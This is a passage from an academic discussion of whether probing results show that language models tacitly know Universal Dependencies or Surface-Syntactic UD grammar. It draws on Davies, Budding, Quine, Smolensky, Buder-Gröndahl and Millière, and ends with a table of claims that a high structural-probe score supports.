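Davies thought that networks of the usual kind fail the third condition. They represent *coffee* slightly differently in *drinking coffee* and *a cup of coffee*, so the two inputs have no exact property in common. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that similar vectors are enough if they lead to the same processing, and that language models can meet the conditions in this weaker form.

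Budding's evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the weights of GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit should have affected only one of them. Budding sees such interventions as an answer to Quine, because two systems that behave alike can respond differently to the same edit.

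Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or changed other facts, and later work found that edits in other places could be about as effective, so it is unclear where the common cause is. The evidence also concerns facts rather than syntax. Telling a common cause from memorisation is easier than choosing between UD and SUD, because the rules in both columns of the table above involve common causes and differ only in which sentences share one.

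A grammar could also describe a network without the network knowing it in any sense. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses Paul Smolensky's view that a grammar describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, much as Newton's physics is a good approximation within limits. On this view, the grammar plays no part in explaining how the network works. If this is right, UD and SUD could both be useful approximations, and a probe's errors might show where each stops being accurate.

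### What "represents" could mean

Buder-Gröndahl, in *Linguistic representations in large language models*, doubts that claims about representation are informative as they stand, because the claim that language models have linguistic representations is trivially true on some readings of "linguistic representation" and trivially false on others.

If "represents UD" means only that a model's hidden states contain enough information to work out the UD tree, then by Pimentel and colleagues' argument almost any network that keeps different sentences distinct represents UD, and it represents SUD equally. If it means that the model stores a list of words with their heads, as a parsing program might, then an ordinary transformer doesn't represent UD. Buder-Gröndahl thinks that a definition between these two is necessary but harder to find than people expect. Evans and Davies's criterion is one candidate,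 because a model could fail to meet it, yet it doesn't require the model to store explicit trees.

Millière's surveys are more optimistic. Millière and Buckner regard decoding as merely correlational, but they conclude from behavioural tests and interventions together that modern models can be sensitive to hierarchical structure. *Language Models as Models of Language* argues that controlled training and causal interventions could even help test theories of human linguistic competence. These conclusions don't conflict with Buder-Gröndahl's doubts about formalisms, since a model can be sensitive to hierarchy without encoding UD's hierarchy in particular.

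### Are UD and SUD two notations?

The dispute between UD and SUD might also be only about notation. Two theories are notational variants if they make the same claims in different forms, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can express the same temperature. Kent Johnson argued in *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics* (2015) that the content of such theories lies in what stays the same when we translate between them. If UD and SUD are notational variants, a model can learn only what they have in common, so it can't learn that the main verb rather than the auxiliary is the head.

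UD and SUD analyses of a sentence share more than the links that appear in both trees. In *the dog has chased the cat from the room*, the shared links leave *the dog* unconnected to the rest of the sentence, because *dog* depends on *chased* in UD and on *has* in SUD. Yet both analyses make *the dog* the subject of the clause. Converting one analysis into the other preserves that information, but changes the link that expresses it and the tree distance between *dog* and *chased*. If the formalisms are only notations, the structural probe learns to reproduce distances that depend partly on the notation.

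One reply is that the two schemes really do differ over which words are heads. In SUD, an auxiliary governs its phrase, while in UD it only marks a structure that content words form. Kulmizev and Nivre similarly distinguish syntactic structure from its coding properties, which are the devices languages use to express it, such as word order, function words and endings. They also argue that formalisms are not strictly commensurable when conversion between them loses information. A converter can sometimes restore what is missing, such as SUD's ranking of *has* above *been* in *has been chased*, but UD's tree itself does not include that ranking.

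The two schemes may have different purposes, with SUD describing distribution and UD supporting comparison between languages. Both can be correct, and a model could contain information about both. They are competing accounts of a model only if we say what a head is supposed to do inside it, such as supplying the number for agreement.

### What one high score lets us say

Suppose a structural probe trained on UD reaches a high UUAS on a single model, and we know nothing else about the model. None of these positions lets us conclude from this that the model knows UD rather than SUD, but they allow different weaker claims.

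| Position | What we may say | What we may not yet say |
|---|---|---|
| Quine | The hidden states fit UD trees to this extent. | UD guides the model. |
| Chomsky | UD is a hypothesis about the model's grammar, and the score is some evidence for it. | UD is the best hypothesis. |
| Evans, Davies and Budding | The hidden states contain information that a common cause might use. | The model tacitly knows UD's rules. |
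| Buder-Gröndahl | This probe maps these hidden states to UD trees with this accuracy. | The model represents UD trees, unless we define "represents". |
| Millière and Buckner | Information about UD trees is present in the hidden states. | The model relies on that information. |
| UD and SUD are notational variants | The hidden states contain much of the structure that both formalisms express. | The model treats main verbs rather than auxiliaries as heads. |
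| UD and SUD make different claims about heads | The probe recovers most of UD's links. | The probe recovers UD's heads, since UUAS ignores direction. |
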